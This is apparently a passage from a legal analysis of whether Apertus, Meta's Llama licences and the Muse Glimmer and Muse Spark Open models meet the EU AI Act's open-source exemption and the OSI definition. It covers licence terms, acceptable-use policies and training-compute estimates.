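Apertus, a Swiss model from EPFL, ETH Zurich and partner institutions, is a less certain case. The European Open Source AI Index lists the training data of its base model as released and documented, and EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* gives the licence as Apache 2.0. But the developers also have an acceptable use policy. According to the competition Hack Apertus, people must log in to Hugging Face and accept conditions before downloading the version 1.5 weights.

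Such conditions are hard to reconcile with the freedom to use a system without asking permission. A contributor to *Apertus*, a thread on the OSI's forum, argued that the problem is limited because someone who accepts the policy can pass on the unmodified model under Apache 2.0, and the next person has to comply only with that licence. But the OSAID covers how a developer makes a system available as well as its licence, so it is doubtful whether the official download qualifies.

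The Commission would ask whether the login is a reasonable safety check and whether the policy limits use only as far as safety requires. The login alone should not disqualify Apertus from the exemption, but the policy's other obligations could if they bind users and go beyond what the Guidelines allow.

### A documented model sold for a price

Suppose a company publishes complete Data Information and code for a model but sells the weights for EUR 5,000 a copy. Buyers may use, modify and redistribute the weights for any purpose, and may give copies away.

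The company does not qualify for the exemption, because it charges for the model and the weights are not publicly available.

A model that is sold can probably meet the OSAID, which has no rule against charging. The Free Software Definition, from which the OSI took its four freedoms, expressly lets people sell copies. The main difficulty is that the OSAID refers to parameters being "freely available to all". In context this seems to mean free of legal restrictions, because the next sentence says that parameters may be free by nature or may need a licence to ensure their freedom. The FAQ, however, describes open-source AI as "made freely available", so a critic could argue that a model sold for a price does not qualify.

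The first buyer could upload the weights to a public repository, where everyone else could download them for free. This would remove any practical obstacle to the four freedoms, but the company would still have to provide the full documentation under the AI Act for as long as it sold the model.

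## Whether Meta's Llama and Muse licences qualify

Meta called its Llama language models open source for years, but their licence fails both the Commission's test and the OSI's. Meta has since released two models under other licences. Muse Glimmer, released under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, appears to qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. Muse Spark Open, a much larger model released in October 2026, does not qualify because some companies need a separate agreement to host it. The licence makes little difference for Meta's largest models, since a model with systemic risk gets no exemption under any licence.

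### The 700-million-user threshold

Like an open-source licence, Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets people use, copy, modify and distribute the model worldwide without paying royalties. But Section 2 withholds these rights from any company that, together with its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before the model's release. Such a company has to request a licence, which Meta may grant or refuse "in its sole discretion". The Llama 4 licence has the same threshold.

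Paragraph 83 of the Guidelines gives almost exactly this term as an example of what disqualifies a licence. The only real difference is that Meta counts users at the release date. A start-up that later passes the threshold keeps its rights to that version, but would need Meta's permission for any version released after that point.

Meta could argue that a term affecting so few companies should not disqualify it from the exemption. Nearly everyone gets all four rights, and restricting Meta's largest competitors doesn't make the published weights any less transparent. Article 53(2) also doesn't expressly require the licence to grant the rights to everyone.

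This argument is unlikely to succeed. The Commission defines access as a right of "anyone interested" and makes no exception for restrictions that affect only a few firms. The exemption is also meant to promote innovation, and Meta's threshold shuts out some of the companies best placed to compete with Meta. The threshold is unrelated to safety, so Meta cannot rely on paragraph 84. A court could still side with Meta, but it would have to read "free and open-source" more loosely than software developers do, since the OSI's definition for software forbids discrimination against any person or group.

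The threshold also fails the OSAID, because it makes some companies ask for permission.

### The label, the banned uses and the lawsuit clause

Anyone who distributes Llama, or a product that contains it, must prominently display "Built with Llama" on a related website, interface or document. The Guidelines probably allow this requirement as a form of attribution. The OSI has also approved a software licence that requires a visible credit, the Common Public Attribution License.

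The naming rule is harder to defend. A developer who uses Llama's output to train another model and then distributes that model must put "Llama" at the beginning of its name, although a line in the documentation would credit Meta just as well. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the rule applies even if the new model contains no part of Llama. If a second company had the same rule, nobody could distribute a model trained on the output of both companies' models, because its name could begin with only one of the required words.

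The licence also incorporates a list of banned uses. Many of the bans in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) fit paragraph 84, such as those on terrorism, child exploitation and chemical weapons. But Meta also bans the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technology and heavy machinery. According to its FAQ, for example, an electricity company may not use Llama to help manage a city's grid, whatever official certification the company holds. As with the broader OpenRAIL bans, Meta would struggle to show that a total ban is proportionate, because the AI Act permits AI in critical infrastructure with safeguards.

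Another term forbids people to remove safety measures or "enable functionality disabled by Meta". This limits how people may modify the model as well as how they may use it. A developer who switched on a harmless feature that Meta had turned off would breach the policy.

Meta grants exceptions to its use restrictions case by case. In November 2024, for example, it opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors despite its ban on military use. Exceptions at Meta's discretion do not fit well with the objective criteria that the Guidelines require. The OSI rejects any licence that bans particular uses.

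Finally, users lose their whole licence if they sue Meta or anyone else on the grounds that Llama or its output infringes their intellectual property, including copyright. Apache 2.0 has a similar clause, but it covers only patent claims and ends only the patent licence. If a newspaper publisher used Llama to sort its archive, discovered that the model reproduced its articles, and sued, it would have to stop using the model and delete it.

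The Guidelines do not mention lawsuit clauses, but Meta's clause does not fit any kind of restriction they allow. It also discourages copyright holders from enforcing their rights. The clause alone could well disqualify the licence.

### The exclusion of EU companies

Meta does not license its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, to people domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. The exclusion is in the use policies for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. Meta said in July 2024 that European regulation was too unpredictable for it to release multimodal models there. Text-only models such as Llama 3.3 70B remain available, but the exclusion covers both published Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, because they are multimodal.

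The exclusion clearly fails the Commission's test. Meta refuses every EU company the rights to use, modify and distribute the model, however trustworthy the company is, so the exclusion is not one of the safety checks that paragraph 79 allows.

To keep the models off the EU market and so avoid the duties of a provider, Meta would also have to exclude their use inside products intended for that market, under paragraph 59. But its exclusion "does not apply to end users of a product or service" that incorporates the models. The FAQ adds that companies based elsewhere may sell such products in the EU, and may even have developers in their EU offices work on them.

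A start-up in Berlin therefore cannot build on Llama 4, but a competitor in Boston can, and may sell the result to customers in Berlin. Once it does, Llama 4 is on the EU market and Meta is its provider. The exclusion disqualifies Meta from the exemption without relieving it of any duties.

### The dispute over the label

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the company's main case in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that developers should be able to adapt models with their own data and run them wherever they like, without depending on a closed supplier. Llama gives most developers this freedom, but the essay does not explain why a licence that denies it to others should count as open source. Meta is more cautious in its FAQ, where it answers the question of whether Llama models are open source by describing the licence as "bespoke commercial", without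 saying yes.

The OSI rejected Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source when the model was released in 2023, because the licence excluded some users and some purposes. On 10 April 2025, Sippel, Gregorová, Ruotolo and other members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty. In *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), they asked the Commission to clarify that models with such restrictions are not open source under the AI Act, to follow international work on a definition and to consider issuing guidance. Of the 31 signatories, 18 were Socialists and Democrats, including Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. The others included conservatives, liberals, Greens, a member of the Left and one without a group.

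The letter was partly wrong about Llama. The signatories wrote that Meta prohibits using Llama to train other AI systems, but Meta had replaced that ban with the naming rule in Llama 3.1, nine months before the letter. They also wrote that anyone who builds a highly successful system on Llama has to negotiate a special licence, but success after a version's release date does not trigger that requirement for that version.

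The Commission met the signatories' main request on licences. Its consultation text, published 12 days after the request, did not mention user thresholds, but the final Guidelines do, without naming Meta. The signatories had also complained that companies withhold code and information about training data, but the Commission did not adopt their view on this.

Willison (2025) suggested in *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source* that Meta uses the term "open source" partly because the AI Act has special rules for open-source models and does not rely on the OSI's definition. Steve O'Grady, a software industry analyst, replied that Meta had misused the term long before the Act, for example with a custom licence for its programming library React in 2017. Meta also called Llama 2 open source a year before the Act became law. The Act's exemption may have given Meta another reason to keep the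 label, but it cannot have been the original reason. The label has no legal effect, because the exemption depends on the licence terms.

### How much the exemption would be worth to Meta

The exemption could never have covered Meta's largest Llama model. Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* puts the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold for systemic risk. Other Llama models are below it:

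| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP |

These estimates use the usual rule of thumb, which the European Commission gives in the annex to the Guidelines for some dense models, meaning models that use all their parameters for every token. The Llama 4 models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so the table counts only that part. This follows the Commission's more general method of counting the operations actually performed during training.

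For the three smaller models, a qualifying licence would exempt Meta from the technical documentation requirements. It would also exempt Meta from appointing a representative, but Meta may not need one anyway, because the requirement does not apply to providers established in the EU. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the later Muse Spark model, names the company's Irish subsidiary as the provider. If the same subsidiary is the provider of Llama, Meta does not need a representative under any licence.

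Writing the documentation is a small expense for a company of Meta's size. Meta might care more about not having to set out the details of its training, though the AI Office could still ask for them. But Meta would risk a fine if it relied on the exemption and was wrong. The maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be nearly $5 billion based on Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion.

The exemption is somewhat more valuable to Meta because the company has not signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. Meta had still not signed by July 2026, according to its training summary, last updated that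 month. Companies that do not sign have to show that they comply in some other way, for example by comparing their own measures with the code, and the Commission warns that they may get more requests for information. With the exemption, Meta would have fewer duties to show compliance with.

Meta released all these Llama models before August 2025, so it has until 2 August 2027 to make them comply with the AI Act. Its 2026 models have no such grace period.

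### Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a personal computer. It was Meta's first open release in more than a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Zuckerberg published another essay the same day, promising more open-source models and calling on the US government to reduce the regulatory obstacles to developing them.

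Apache 2.0 grants all four rights, with no user threshold and no exclusion of EU companies. The model card, the developer's published description of the model, also appears to contain the information the exemption requires. The copy in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* gives the number and size of the layers, the kinds of input and output, the recommended settings and the known limitations.

The card also mentions a separate usage policy and says the model is not intended for people under 18. The Llama licence expressly makes Meta's use policy part of the agreement, but Apache 2.0 does not. As long as Meta presents the policy and the age guidance as advice, they should not affect the exemption.

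Muse Glimmer's training compute is uncertain because Meta has not published the number of training tokens. By the usual formula, the model would reach the systemic-risk threshold at about 56 trillion tokens. But Meta trained it partly on text generated by Muse Spark, and the computation used to generate private training data counts towards the total. If Muse Spark uses 42 billion parameters per token, as its open version does, generating a token takes about half as much computation as training Muse Glimmer on it. Even if Muse Spark had generated all the data, Muse Glimmer would reach the threshold at about 38 trillion tokens, or somewhat fewer if Meta discarded much of the generated text. Muse Glimmer is therefore probably below the threshold. Meta also rates it as generally less capable than Muse Spark.

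Muse Glimmer still fails the OSI definition. Meta describes the training data in a single sentence, as a mixture of public data, data from third parties and information from its own services. Nobody could build a similar dataset from that description, and the list of released files includes no training code.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta returned to a restrictive licence for Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls the model "open-weight" and says that the Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms". Riley (2026) reports the main terms in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. Developers may adapt the model and include it in their own software for free. A company that sells access to the model as a hosted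 service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses.

The hosting term disqualifies the licence under paragraph 83, which rules out separate commercial licences for specific uses. If Meta charges for the agreement, the term is probably also monetisation under paragraph 86, because companies above a certain size would have to pay. A company with $20 million in revenue is not large by EU standards, and hosting is one of the main ways to make money from an open-weight model, so Meta cannot argue that the term affects only a few very large companies.

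The model fails the OSI definition for the same reason, and because of the banned uses. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes code that Meta released for running the model efficiently, and support for fine-tuning it. The OSI also requires the code that Meta used to prepare the data and train the original model.

According to the software company Mixpeek, the weights are gated on Hugging Face, so people must share contact details, and sometimes wait for approval, before downloading them. The Commission would accept this as a safety check, but not if Meta used the details commercially.

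Muse Spark Open would probably not qualify for the exemption even if its licence met every requirement, because its training compute probably exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Based on the 42 billion parameters used for each token, training reaches that level at about 40 trillion tokens. Counting all 816 billion parameters would lower this to about 2 trillion tokens, but would include operations that never took place. Meta has not published an exact token count, but its training summary for Muse Spark lists more than 10 trillion tokens each for text, for images and video, and for audio. This is the highest band on the form, so the real amounts could be much larger.

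If Meta trained Muse Spark Open on the same data in a single pass, the 30 trillion tokens would require at least about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which Meta says it used, add to that. The total is therefore likely to exceed the threshold, and even if it doesn't, the Commission could designate the model for its capabilities. In *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) made a similar point about Muse Spark 1.3, a newer model whose weights Meta had not yet decided to publish.

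Meta has to document Muse Spark Open whether the model is above or below the systemic-risk threshold. If the model has systemic risk, switching to Apache 2.0 would not remove this obligation.

Meta's training summary for Muse Spark also looks incomplete. The Commission's form has a field for the most relevant domains scraped, but Meta names none and refers readers to a web page about its crawlers.
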